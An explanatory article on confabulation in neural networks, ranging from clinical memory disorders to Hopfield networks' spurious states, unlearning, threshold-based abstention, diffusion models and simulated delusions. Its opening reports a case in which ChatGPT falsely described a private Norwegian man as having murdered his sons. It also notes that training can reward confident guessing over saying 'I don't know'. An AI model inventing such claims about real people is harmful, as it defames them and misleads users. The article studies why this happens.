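# Confabulation in neural networks: why they invent answers where they know little

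## What confabulation means and when a network's knowledge is sparse

A neural network confabulates when it lacks or cannot access the knowledge needed for a correct answer and produces a plausible but false one instead, with no intent to deceive. The word comes from neurology, where doctors use it to describe the behaviour of patients with damaged memories. Researchers described confabulation in small memory networks in the early 1980s, and it is now a familiar fault of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

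In August 2024 a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The reply described him as a father from Trondheim who had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering his two young sons, who had died in a pond in December 2020. Holmen had never been accused of any crime, according to Noyb, the digital rights group that filed a complaint for him. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that the invented story included a true detail, since the age gap between the boys was roughly right. When Holmen entered his brother's name, the chatbot produced several different stories, all of them wrong. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, replied that the complaint concerned an older version and that it had since added online search.

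Most people call such an answer a hallucination, but that word covers any plausible false statement by a language model, including a mistake repeated from its training text. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies repeated mistakes as misinformation rather than confabulation, because the model had no gap to fill. Holmen's case looks like confabulation, since there is little text about a private citizen for a model to learn from. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Noyb complained that the company does not answer requests to see what data the system holds.

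### The patients behind the word

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients in the late nineteenth century. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a more recent case, a 61-year-old man called C who drank a bottle of whisky a day. C had the syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1. In August of a year in the early 2000s, he gave the date as December 1976 and his age as 42. He said he had not seen his brother for ages because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited him every week. C's general intelligence had declined little, with an IQ of 90 against an estimated 101 before the illness.

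Kopelman's team also asked C a standard set of questions, including some whose correct answer is "I don't know." C answered those anyway. He said Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. When asked about the previous year, he said he had been working as an aircraft technician, a job he had held thirty years earlier but not that year.

Neurologists distinguish provoked confabulation, which comes in reply to a direct question, from spontaneous confabulation, which needs no outside prompt. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory, from a dreamlike kind that arises unasked. Kopelman later supplied the present names. A chatbot's false answers are provoked, since a chatbot produces text only after a prompt. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*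 (2026) uses provoked confabulation to build test data by asking people questions whose answers they do not know. One participant, asked about American retirement accounts, made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals, described entirely in the terms of financial regulation.

Patients' inventions are mostly this sober. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) report in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that bizarre or fantastic stories made up under 5% of confabulations in the studies they draw on. The rest are mainly habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for a single real occasion. When asked how her illness began, one woman gave an answer that was recognizably false only because she was 67. She said that she had had a sore throat and could not go to school, so her mother called the doctor.

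Confabulation takes more than a gap in memory, contrary to the popular picture of it as gap-filling. Memory for personal events depends on the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that patients who have lost all of it, on both sides of the brain, are profoundly amnesic but do not confabulate. A review of 79 confabulating patients found no hippocampal damage in any of them. For confabulation to occur, some mechanism must keep producing recollections after the means of getting them right has failed. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* attributes some of the confabulations that come up in conversation to a wish to cover the gap, but finds no link between that wish and the spontaneous confabulations that patients act on.

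### Why a network has no empty drawer

A database stores each fact in its own record, so a search for "Holmen" returns an empty result if no record matches. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training stores every fact the network learns by adjusting the same set of weights, so the network has no separate records to search.

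A toy network illustrates the consequence. It names the town where a person lives, and it has six input units and two output units, one for Oslo and one for Bergen. Three active inputs represent each person. Each training example pairs a person with a town and adds 1 to the weight from each active input to that town. In the training set, Anna lives in Oslo, and Bjørn and Carl live in Bergen. To answer a query about a person, the network switches on that person's inputs, adds up the weights from them to each town, and outputs the town with the larger sum.

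| Query | Active inputs | Sum for Oslo | Sum for Bergen | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | Oslo, correct |
| Bjørn | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 4 | Bergen, correct |
| Carl | 1, 5, 6 | 1 | 4 | Bergen, correct |
| Dina, absent from training | 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | Bergen, with no basis |

The weight from input 5 to Bergen is 2. Half of it comes from Bjørn and half from Carl, but that split can't be recovered from the number. Dina's three inputs happen to connect to weights learned from facts about other people, so the network gives a town for her as well. Her answer wins by two points, a larger margin than the one point for Anna's true answer. A simple cut-off wouldn't help, because the winning sum is 3 in both cases, and any threshold that withholds Dina's answer also withholds Anna's. For the network to answer "no entry found", its designer has to add either a third output, with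 training examples that switch it on, or a separate check on whether the input matches anything from training.

Language models are vastly larger and learn by a subtler rule, but they too compute an output for any input. The text they produce consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

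*p*(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the question, so there is always a most likely token, even if training never supplied the fact. The model can output "I don't know", but that reply competes on probability with any made-up date or prison sentence.

Two stages of training affect how often a model invents an answer. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token from a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts it towards the behaviour its developers want, often using human ratings. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, trace factual mistakes to both stages, which probably failed to capture the patterns that accurate answers need. They argue that a system that works by general patterns is bound to make mistakes on content that does not fit them easily. Examples of such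 content include where a person lives and what became of his children. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or giving the equivalent response in a simpler network, but it can also teach a model to guess. According to a common explanation, repeated in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, models guess because training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention.

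Abstaining at the right times depends on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not prevent confabulation, because the system also needs a way to turn low confidence into an abstention. If a calibrated model gives a birthday with 30% confidence but leaves out the percentage, it will mislead its reader seven times in ten.

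### Three ways of knowing little, three ways of asking on

"Sparse knowledge" can mean that each fact appeared rarely in the network's training text. A fact may be missing from that text, or it may be present but not learned well enough. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call the first case absent knowledge and the second underlearned knowledge.

Sparse knowledge can also mean that true facts are rare among plausible claims. A person has one birthday, but the other 364 days of the year would sound just as plausible. Suppose a system judges 1,000 plausible claims, of which 10 are true, and accepts all the true ones and only 2% of the false ones. It then accepts 10 truths and about 20 false positives, which are claims it mistakes for stored facts. About two thirds of the claims it accepts are false, even though its 2% error rate seems excellent.

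The query can also contain too little information. Someone who asks a chatbot when the war ended hasn't said which war, so the model may give the wrong date even if it has learned when every war ended. De Boer and colleagues list vague or ambiguous prompts and missing information as separate conditions in which language models confabulate. With a vague prompt, they do so because they fill in the unstated details with assumptions from their training. In a small memory network, the equivalent is a fragment of a stored pattern that is so short or damaged that it fits several memories.

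These conditions can occur separately, but Holmen's query probably met all three: the person was obscure, a great many life stories were possible, and the query gave only a name, with no town or profession.

The phrase "keeps querying" is equally vague. It may mean asking many different questions, in which case false answers accumulate even at a constant error rate. At 1%, a million questions produce ten thousand false answers. It may also mean repeating the same question, which shows whether the answer stays the same. The stories about Holmen's brother suggest that it often does not. However, repeating a question within one conversation is a poor test because earlier text influences later answers, and Noyb conceded that Holmen's previous searches could have influenced what he got.

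The remaining sense is a search that continues until something is found. If the thing sought does not exist, this stopping rule leads to error, because a search with no option to give up will eventually accept a false candidate. If each candidate has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly accepted, a search through 100 candidates has a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

Real systems combine these conditions differently. A small memory network typically receives a query that contains too little information. A language model answering from memory usually fails because the fact appeared rarely in its training data or because many false answers are also plausible, and its millions of users ask many different questions. An agent, a language model that runs searches and reads the results by itself, adds the problem of a search that does not stop.

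### The quarrel over the name

Ars Technica journalist Benj Edwards argued in 2023 that "confabulation" was a better metaphor than "hallucination", though an imperfect one. Pantsar and Fabry quote his reason, that in a chatbot's errors "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made the medical case later that year in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. A hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid. Their argument about perception is sound, but their explanation of the errors is weaker. They attribute the errors to randomness in a model's output, yet many false answers remain when the model always picks its most likely token.

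Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the newer term, "confabulation", is more considerate of people with mental illness, but observe that researchers use the two words interchangeably. De Boer and colleagues would keep both words. They use "confabulation" for chatbots and reserve "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs that transcribe words nobody spoke, where a degraded sound signal plays a role similar to perception. They say the resemblance between patients and programs is in their outward behaviour, and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

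Pantsar and Fabry reject both terms. They argue that confabulation has no agreed meaning even in psychiatry, and that its narrowest sense concerns memories of one's own past, which a chatbot does not have. They also reject "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* defends that word on the grounds that nothing in the process of generating text checks it against the world. Pantsar and Fabry's objections to "confabulation" apply to anyone who infers from the word that a chatbot resembles a patient. They are much weaker against a definition based only on whether the answer is plausible, whether it is false and whether the needed knowledge was available. Those criteria can also be applied to a network with six inputs.

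Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term but try to narrow it to confident errors, so that a model that hedges or answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated. They examined papers from five leading conferences that had the word in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

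Some older papers on neural networks use "confabulation" in a sense that does not imply error. In 2005 the engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen published a theory of thinking under the title "Cogent Confabulation". A news release by the UCSD Jacobs School of Engineering, *ECE Adjunct Professor Opens Neuroscience Lab in Calit2* (2006), summarises it. According to the theory, the cerebral cortex has about 4,000 modules, each with thousands of symbols. Incoming links excite the symbols to different degrees, and the most excited one wins. Hecht-Nielsen called every such contest a confabulation, whether its outcome was right or wrong, and held that all thinking consists of them. This was a bold conjecture about the brain, but it exactly describes the toy network above, where the same contest produces both Anna's true address and Dina's baseless one.

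Even people who now use "confabulation" only for errors disagree about which errors it covers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues reserve it for answers that stay wrong however the question is worded. The clinical sense, which applies below, requires neither. C said that his brother had emigrated, and what mattered to his doctors was that C had no working memory of the weekly visits.

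## The Hopfield network: memories that were never stored

An associative memory is a network that returns a whole stored pattern when given part of it. The physicist John Hopfield described a simple one in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). His example of a stored item was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should bring back the full reference, and ideally so should the misspelling "Vannier". The network needs no separate routine for correcting errors, because recall moves a damaged query towards a stored pattern. But recall can also end at a pattern that nobody stored, and an example small enough to work by hand shows why.

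### Storage, recall and energy

The example comes from *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, by Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983). Their network has *N* units, each with the value +1 or −1. A connection joins every pair of units, and its weight is the same in both directions. To store a set of patterns, the network sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to

*T*ᵢⱼ = Σₛ *μ*ᵢˢ *μ*ⱼˢ

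where *μ*ᵢˢ is the sign of unit *i* in pattern *s*. No unit connects to itself. Each pattern thus adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same sign in it, and subtracts 1 if their signs differ. As in the toy network that named towns, all the patterns share one set of weights.

A query is a starting state, in which some units have the right sign and the rest are wrong or arbitrary. The units then update one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its input from the others,

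*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *μ*ⱼ

and takes the sign of the total.

Hopfield's best-known contribution was to show why this process stops. He gave every state of the network an energy, which in the 1983 version is

*E* = −Σᵢ *h*ᵢ *μ*ᵢ

The energy is low when the units' signs agree with their inputs. Whenever a unit changes sign to match an input of size *h*, the energy falls by 4*h*. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy must eventually stop falling. After about three updates per unit, every unit agrees with its input and the network stops changing. This stable state is called an attractor. Physicists picture the energy as a landscape with an attractor at the bottom of each valley. The starting states that lead to an attractor make up its basin.

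The argument holds for any symmetric weights, whatever patterns produced them. It proves that the network will settle into an attractor, but not that the attractor will match a stored pattern. An attractor that matches no stored pattern is called a spurious state.

The simplest spurious states are stored patterns with every unit's sign reversed. This leaves the product of any two signs unchanged, so the reversed pattern is exactly as stable as the original. Wiskott (2022), in *Hopfield Networks*, shows that even with a single stored pattern, a query with more than half its units wrong ends at the reverse of that pattern.

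### "Walter, grey"

The spurious state in the 1983 example combines pieces of real memories. The network has 16 units and three stored patterns. The first eight units can stand for a name and the last eight for a colour.

| State | Name units | Colour units |
|---|---|---|
| Memory 1: Walter, white | + + + + − − − − | + + − + − + − − |
| Memory 2: Walter, black | + + + + − − − − | − − + − + − + + |
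| Memory 3: Harold, grey | + + − − + + − − | + − − + + − − + |
| Spurious: Walter, grey | + + + + − − − − | + − − + + − − + |

The arithmetic is easier with overlaps. The overlap of two states is the number of units on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. Each memory contributes to a unit's input its sign at that unit times its overlap with the current state. The input is the sum of these three contributions minus three times the unit's own current sign, because no unit connects to itself.

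The three memories have zero overlap with one another, so when the network is in memory 1, its overlaps with them are 16, 0 and 0. Every unit receives an input of size 16 − 3 = 13 with the correct sign, and the energy is −16 × 13 = −208. Recall works near this state. If unit 1 starts with the wrong sign, the overlaps become 14, −2 and −2, and its input is 14 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 13. The unit changes back to +1, and the energy drops from −156 to −208.

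"Walter, grey" has an overlap of 8 with each of the three memories. The memories all have the same sign at units 1, 2, 7 and 8, so each of those units receives an input of size 8 + 8 + 8 − 3 = 21. At each of the other twelve units, two memories agree and the third differs, so the input has size 8 + 8 − 8 − 3 = 5. Every input has the same sign as its unit, so no unit changes. The energy is −(4 × 21 + 12 × 5) = −144. This valley is shallower than a real memory's, but the network cannot leave it.

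At every unit, the spurious state takes the sign that most of the three memories share. White and black are exact opposites in this code, so they cancel, and Harold's grey decides the colour. Hopfield and colleagues describe grey as a category that resembles black and white equally. They stress that the network has not inferred anything from linked facts, and call such combinations "truly spurious 'illogical' associations, but perhaps 'plausible'". The false memory becomes more stable if the two names resemble each other, as Harold and Harry do.

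### Unlearning

Hopfield and colleagues tried to remove such states by running the storage rule backwards. They started the network from a random state, let it settle, and then subtracted a small multiple of the final state's pattern from the weights:

Δ*T*ᵢⱼ = −*ε* *f*ᵢ *f*ⱼ

Here *f* is the network's final state, and the step size *ε* was 0.01. The procedure doesn't require a list of true memories, and it weakens true and false memories alike.

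In the 16-unit example, unlearning "Walter, grey" once raises its energy by 2.4 and the energy of each real memory by 0.48. After 34 repetitions, the twelve weaker units no longer agree with their inputs, so the state is no longer an attractor. By then, the inputs that hold the real memories in place have fallen from 13 to no lower than 10.6.

The experiment used 32 units and five memories. Before unlearning, random starts reached the most accessible memory about three times as often as the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced that ratio to about 1.4 and also reduced the share of starts that ended in spurious states. Deep valleys tend to be wide, so the network falls into them and unlearns them more often. Hopfield and colleagues admitted that this explains why the memories become more equally accessible, but not why the spurious states are so sensitive to unlearning. They also warned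 that too much unlearning destroys the memories. In a doctoral thesis on associative memory, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) adds that the method takes a lot of computation and in practice does not remove spurious states completely.

*Nature* published the experiment alongside Crick and Mitchison's *The function of dream sleep* (1983), which proposed that the brain uses a similar reverse learning in REM sleep to remove unwanted patterns of activity. They summed this up as "We dream in order to forget". By 1986, according to *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), they had retreated to the weaker claim that we dream to reduce fantasy and obsession.

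The 1983 theory included a list of what might go wrong in an overloaded network. It might produce far-fetched combinations ("fantasy") or return the same few states whatever the input ("obsession"). "Walter, grey" would count as a fantasy. Networks that feed back on themselves might also respond to input that should evoke no response ("hallucination"), a much narrower sense of the word than its present use for language models. Hopfield's 1983 paper describes a problem similar to obsession, uneven access to memories, as the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem.

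### Too much stored, or too little asked

All three of these faults come from storing too many patterns. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, a network with 5 random patterns could recall nearly all of them exactly. With 15 patterns, about half remained nearly correct and the others drifted to quite different states. He put the limit at roughly 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated it as 0.138 in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, and textbooks round this to 0.14. At that limit, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong. Beyond it, the stable states close to the stored patterns disappear.

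A system that confabulates because it knows too little seems to have the opposite problem. But the same calculation shows that a light load is no protection against spurious states. An equal blend of three memories, like "Walter, grey", is stable only when the network holds fewer than about 0.03 patterns per unit. A network of 1,000 units with just 20 memories has about 10,000 of these blends. Storing more memories gets rid of them, because the added interference makes them unstable. (The limits apply to very large networks with random patterns. The 16-unit example holds more than its share because its three patterns were a convenient choice.)

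Amit and colleagues reserve the phrase "truly spurious" for another family of states, which do not closely resemble any memory. These states exist at every load, and above 0.051 patterns per unit they have lower energy than the real memories. Checking energy would expose false memories in the 16-unit example, where −144 is easy to tell from −208, but in a more heavily loaded network the lowest-energy states are ones that nobody stored. *Memory Networks with Asymmetric Bonds* (1986) offers a partial remedy by letting the weight from one unit to another differ from the weight in the other direction. In the networks it analyses, this makes the overload states unstable without seriously degrading the memories.

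Knowledge is sparse here mainly because the query contains little information. Suppose the query to the 16-unit network is only the name Walter. The memories of white Walter and black Walter push each colour unit in opposite directions with equal force, and Harold's memory adds no push because his name has zero overlap with Walter's. Every colour unit therefore receives zero input from the name, so the query can't determine which of Walter's two stored colours the network recalls.

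The colour units still need starting signs. If these are random, following all 256 possible starting colours through every order of updates shows that the network ends at "Walter, white" about 45% of the time and at "Walter, black" another 45%. It ends at "Walter, grey" about 5% of the time and at Walter with the reverse of grey another 5%. It never ends without a colour. So the most common wrong response to a poor query is a real memory that nothing in the query favoured, and invented combinations are rarer. Kopelman's patient C made a similar error when he described an old job as the one he had held the previous year.

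Hopfield's own simulations, with 30 units and five memories, follow the same pattern. He counted the mirror images as stored, which made ten valid end states. When the starting state had no more than five wrong units, the network reached the nearest memory over 90% of the time. With 12 wrong units, it did so only 20% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Even from random starts, which didn't cue any particular memory, about 85% of trials ended in one of the ten valid states. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% ended very close to a memory. Some of the ten valid states were 20 times as likely as others, a mild case of obsession in a network that still recalls well.

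Hopfield also considered what happens when the network learns only part of a memory, such as a new person's name without a colour. If names and colours are consistently correlated in the existing memories, the network still forms a stable state that covers all its units, and the missing part follows those correlations. For example, if similar names mostly go with white, the network fills in white for the new person too. Hopfield listed this "capacity for generalization" among the network's useful abilities. It is useful when the colour does go with the name, but the same process produces a confabulation when the missing fact doesn't depend on anything else in memory.

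### A state for "not familiar"

A network could avoid many of these answers if it had a state to settle into when a query matched none of its memories. Hopfield described such a state in 1982, in which all units are off. The units in his paper take the values 0 (off) and 1 (on), and a unit switches on only if its input exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the network is what he called a "forced categorizer", which sorts every query under one of its memories. The all-off state is technically stable, but its energy is much higher than that of the memories, so the network very seldom ends there.

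Raising the threshold for all units reduces the memories' energy advantage and makes the network likely to settle into the all-off state for any query that does not resemble a memory closely enough. Hopfield interpreted this outcome, an early form of abstention, as "positive recognition that the starting state is not familiar".

The 16-unit example shows what the threshold does. With the same weights but 0 in place of −1 in each state, the inputs are as follows.

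| State | Weakest input to a unit that is on | Strongest input to a unit that is off | Stable at threshold 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, white | 5 | −8 | Yes |
| Walter, grey | 1 | −4 | No |
| Walter, all colour units off | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| All units off | none on | 0 | Yes |

A threshold of 4 keeps the three memories and removes "Walter, grey". It also gives a sensible result for the incomplete query. If only the units for Walter's name are on, the network stays in that state and returns the name with the colour blank. If the query is a name that overlaps with neither Walter nor Harold, the network ends with every unit off.

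A higher threshold also makes the network worse at recalling memories it has stored. Suppose unit 1 is switched off in "Walter, white". Its input is 5, enough to switch it back on, but the input to unit 2 has dropped to 2. If unit 2 updates first, it switches off too, and the network fails to recover the memory. With a threshold of zero, the network would have corrected the error. A threshold high enough to reject unfamiliar queries may therefore also reject a real memory when the query contains a single error, and the designer has to decide whether a false memory or a failed recall is worse.

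The next year, Hopfield and colleagues tested whether a threshold effect could replace unlearning, and found that it did not improve the memory as much. They suggested that the threshold effect lacks feedback about which states the network reaches too easily. Their test concerned access to memories and the suppression of spurious ones, but an unfamiliar query needs a response equivalent to "nothing found". *A cognitive and associative memory* (1987) takes a different approach to producing such a response. Its network follows a biological rule that makes all of a neuron's outgoing connections similar in kind, and reportedly gives a clear response to an indistinct input where Hopfield's model does not.

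A Hopfield network's activity can show whether a pattern is familiar even when the network can no longer recall it. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a 100-unit network, so many that none was stable, and measured how many units changed in the first moments after a start. The units changed faster when the network started from an unfamiliar state than from a stored one, and this was enough to tell the two apart most of the time. Detecting the difference requires an additional device that monitors the units as a group, because the final state doesn't contain that information.

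### Spurious states in image generators

For decades researchers treated spurious states as defects, but work on diffusion models, which generate most AI images, has complicated that view. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) treats training as storage and generation as attempted recall, which makes pure noise a query with no information in it.

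The comparison has a mathematical basis. For an idealised model that fits its training images perfectly, the energy has the same form as in a modern descendant of Hopfield's network:

*E*(*x*) = −(1/*β*) log Σₛ exp(−*β* |*x* − *ξ*ₛ|²)

Here *x* is the present image, the *ξ*ₛ are the training images, and *β* is high when there is little noise. With just two memories, at −1 and +1 on a line, the energy has two valleys, one near each memory, if *β* is above 0.5. If *β* is lower, it has a single valley at 0, halfway between them, and recall ends at a point that matches neither.

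Real models do not fit this ideal exactly, so Pham and colleagues looked for spurious states by experiment. They trained models on four collections of small images, using 38 different amounts of data from each, from two images to the full collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. The researchers counted an output as memorised if it closely matched a training image. They counted it as spurious if it matched no training image but the model produced nearly the same image more than once, since repetition suggests an attractor. Outputs that appeared only once and matched no training image counted as generalised.

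Models trained on little data mostly copied it, while those trained on plenty mostly produced new images. Spurious images were most common in the transition between the two. One model, trained on clothes with two sleeves or none, repeatedly produced the same one-sleeved shirt. A smaller test with points on a circle went through the same stages. With two training points the model reproduced them, with nine it began to form attractors where there was no training point, and with 1,000 its outputs lay all around the circle. In one image collection, spurious images had lower average energy during the transition than either copies or new images, much as spurious states do in a heavily loaded Hopfield network.

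The parallel has limits. "Walter, grey" is a blend of stored memories, but Pham and colleagues do not claim that the spurious images are blends of stored ones. Their evidence from Stable Diffusion, a commercial-scale model, is a few hand-picked examples, such as a room whose rug and curtains differ from those in the training image.

Still, the results give a reason to hesitate before removing every spurious state. If these states are a step towards making new images, perfect unlearning might leave a model that could only copy. Pham notes that the states mark the beginning of generalisation, but that nobody has proved they cause it. He suggests using them as a warning that a model is close to memorising, so that its developers can stop training or add data. He also cites work on Hopfield-type networks whose patterns share an underlying structure. When overloaded, such a network can form attractors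 near examples it was never trained on and still keep its stored ones. Pham finds comparable basins in small diffusion language models.

Whether a new attractor is useful depends on what the network has to produce. Points on a circle follow a rule, so a model that has learned enough of them can fill in the rest correctly. If an image generator invents a one-sleeved shirt, the worst result is an odd picture. But the colour that goes with Walter follows no rule, and a memory that fills it in from its neighbours creates a false record. Here Hopfield's threshold has an advantage over unlearning because it lets the network leave the colour blank.

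## Networks deprived of input: simulated delusions and damage

A network with Hopfield's threshold can become inactive when a query resembles none of its memories. Whether it does depends on how strongly the query drives the units relative to the connections among them. In three simulations published between 1994 and 2011, researchers changed the input or connections of trained networks, which then produced content that their input did not support.

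### Memories that return without a cue

Schizophrenia is a psychiatric illness whose symptoms include hallucinations and delusions (persistent unrealistic beliefs). In 1992, J. R. Stevens proposed that it begins when nerve fibres from the temporal lobe, a region important for memory, degenerate and the areas they reached grow new connections in response. Ruppin, Reggia and Horn built a network to study how such regrowth would affect memory in *A Neural Model of Delusions and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* (1994).

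Their network represents a small piece of the frontal cortex. Its *N* units are either on (1) or off (0), and each memory switches on only a small fraction *p* of them. The weights of the internal connections follow a rule much like Hopfield's:

*w*ᵢⱼ = (*c*/*N*) Σₛ (*ξ*ᵢˢ − *p*)(*ξ*ⱼˢ − *p*)

Here *ξ*ᵢˢ is the state of unit *i* in memory *s*, and *c* sets the strength of all the internal connections together. A cue from outside adds an amount *e* to the input of every unit that is on in the cued memory. The total input to a unit is therefore

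*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *S*ⱼ + *e* *ξ*ᵢ

where *S*ⱼ is the current state of unit *j* and *ξ*ᵢ belongs to the cued memory. At the next update the unit is on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*h*ᵢ − *θ*)/*T*))

The threshold is *θ*, and *T* is the level of noise, which represents signals from the rest of the cortex. With little noise, a unit almost never comes on unless its input reaches the threshold. More noise lets it come on with less input.

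In the undamaged network, the cue strength *e* was 0.035, the internal connection strength *c* was 1 and the noise level *T* was 0.005, and each cue retrieved the right memory. Ruppin and colleagues then weakened the cue, in some runs to 0.005, which impaired recall. Up to a point, they could restore it by raising the noise or strengthening the internal connections, and doing both worked better than doing either alone. This fits the observation that memory stays fairly intact in schizophrenia until late in the illness.

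The remedies had a side effect. Without a cue, the network can remain in a state of low, random activity, much like Hopfield's "not familiar" state. Once the noise or the internal connections passed a certain strength, the network began to leave that state on its own and settle into one of its stored memories.

An example shows why the same change causes both effects. Suppose each memory switches on a tenth of the units, the threshold is 0.05, and the memories do not interfere with one another. If a share *m* of one memory's units is on and almost nothing else is, the internal connections give every unit in that memory an input of 0.081 × *c* × *m*. With the original cue of 0.035, a unit in the cued memory falls 0.015 short of the threshold, and noise switches on about 5% of these units at the first update. Their input helps switch on the others, so the share rises to 10%, 19% and 53% at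 the next three updates, and then to nearly all. With a cue of 0.015, fewer than 0.1% of the units come on, and recall never starts.

| Condition | *e* | *c* | *T* | Does the cue bring back the memory? | Share of a memory that must come on by chance to start uncued recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.035 | 1 | 0.005 | Yes | about 66% |
| Weak cue | 0.015 | 1 | 0.005 | No | about 66% |
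| Weak cue, some compensation | 0.015 | 2 | 0.010 | Yes | about 24% |
| Weak cue, heavy compensation | 0.015 | 4 | 0.010 | Yes | about 8% |

In a memory of 40 units, 24% is about ten units and 8% is about four. At the higher noise level, each unit turns on by chance in roughly one update in 150, so ten almost never turn on together, but four do every few thousand updates. The internal connections then tend to turn on the rest, just as they would after a genuine cue.

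Compensation can't favour cued recall alone, because the internal connections add the same support whether a cue or noise turned on the first few units. In these equations, doubling *c* has the same effect as halving the threshold, the cue and the noise together. A network that compensates for weak input by strengthening its internal connections therefore also lowers, in effect, the threshold that Hopfield relied on to keep the network silent.

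Ruppin and colleagues next let the network keep learning from its own activity by adding a rule that strengthened the connections between units that had stayed on together for several updates. The rule is roughly the reverse of Hopfield's unlearning, which subtracts whatever state the network reaches. A memory that came up by chance became stronger and so came up more often. After several hundred trials, one or two of the stored memories accounted for nearly all the uncued recalls. Without uncued recall, the same rule made no memory dominant.

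The narrowing ended after a few hundred more trials, when the network formed a spurious state, a mixture that did not closely resemble any memory, and could no longer retrieve anything. Ruppin and colleagues compare the narrow phase with delusions that return to a few themes, and the collapse with the tendency of delusions and hallucinations to fade as the illness progresses. They also made predictions that could be tested in patients. For example, autopsies should find more regrown connections in patients with a recent history of severe psychotic symptoms, and many different everyday cues should trigger a patient's dominant delusion.

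In the narrow phase, the network retrieves a real stored memory that is wrong only as a response to the present situation. Because no question prompts the retrieval, the closest clinical parallel is spontaneous confabulation. The model doesn't explain how a patient comes to believe something that never happened to anyone.

A later simulation, *Modeling the contribution of theta-gamma coupling to sequential memory, imagination, and dreaming*, produced something closer to invented content. Its network stores episodes as sequences, and certain connections keep different episodes from becoming active at the same moment. When those connections were at half strength and the network received strong noise but no outside input, features of several episodes appeared together. When the connections were weakened but a cue was present, the network still recalled its stored sequences correctly, so a test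 of cued recall would again have missed the problem.

### Cutting connections while the input stays the same

The physicist Stephen Thaler damaged the network itself. In *Death of a Gedanken Creature* (1995) he imagined an animal with two sensors that each give 0 or 1. Equal signals mean food and different signals mean a predator. The animal's nervous system produces 0 to approach or 1 to flee, so it has no output for "nothing there".

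The simplest version has one hidden unit between the sensors and the output. When both sensors give 1, the hidden unit receives 2, exceeds its threshold of 1.5 and sends −2 to the output unit. Each sensor also sends 1 directly to the output unit. The total is 0, below the output threshold of 0.5, so the animal approaches its food. If the connection that carries the −2 breaks, the output unit receives 2 and the animal flees from the food. If every connection breaks, the output unit receives 0 and the animal approaches to eat, even though no signal from its sensors gets through. Thaler called such a response a "virtual input", because the broken connections have the same effect as a different object in front of the sensors.

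Thaler then trained a larger network, with 15 connections, on the same task and simulated 10,000 deaths by cutting connections at random. Both sensors stayed at ½, a value that signals neither food nor a predator. The damaged networks still gave the two trained outputs, 0 and 1, but they also repeatedly gave 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. He suggested that 0.27 could mean food with some danger and 0.73 a slow predator that might be worth eating. He acknowledged that these were human interpretations and that the creature would have only a confusing signal.

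The middle values may recur because the cuts have removed every connection into the output unit. Its value then depends only on its own threshold, so it is the same in every simulated death. With only one output number, the experiment can't distinguish a new concept that mixes two learned ideas from a signal that no longer carries information.

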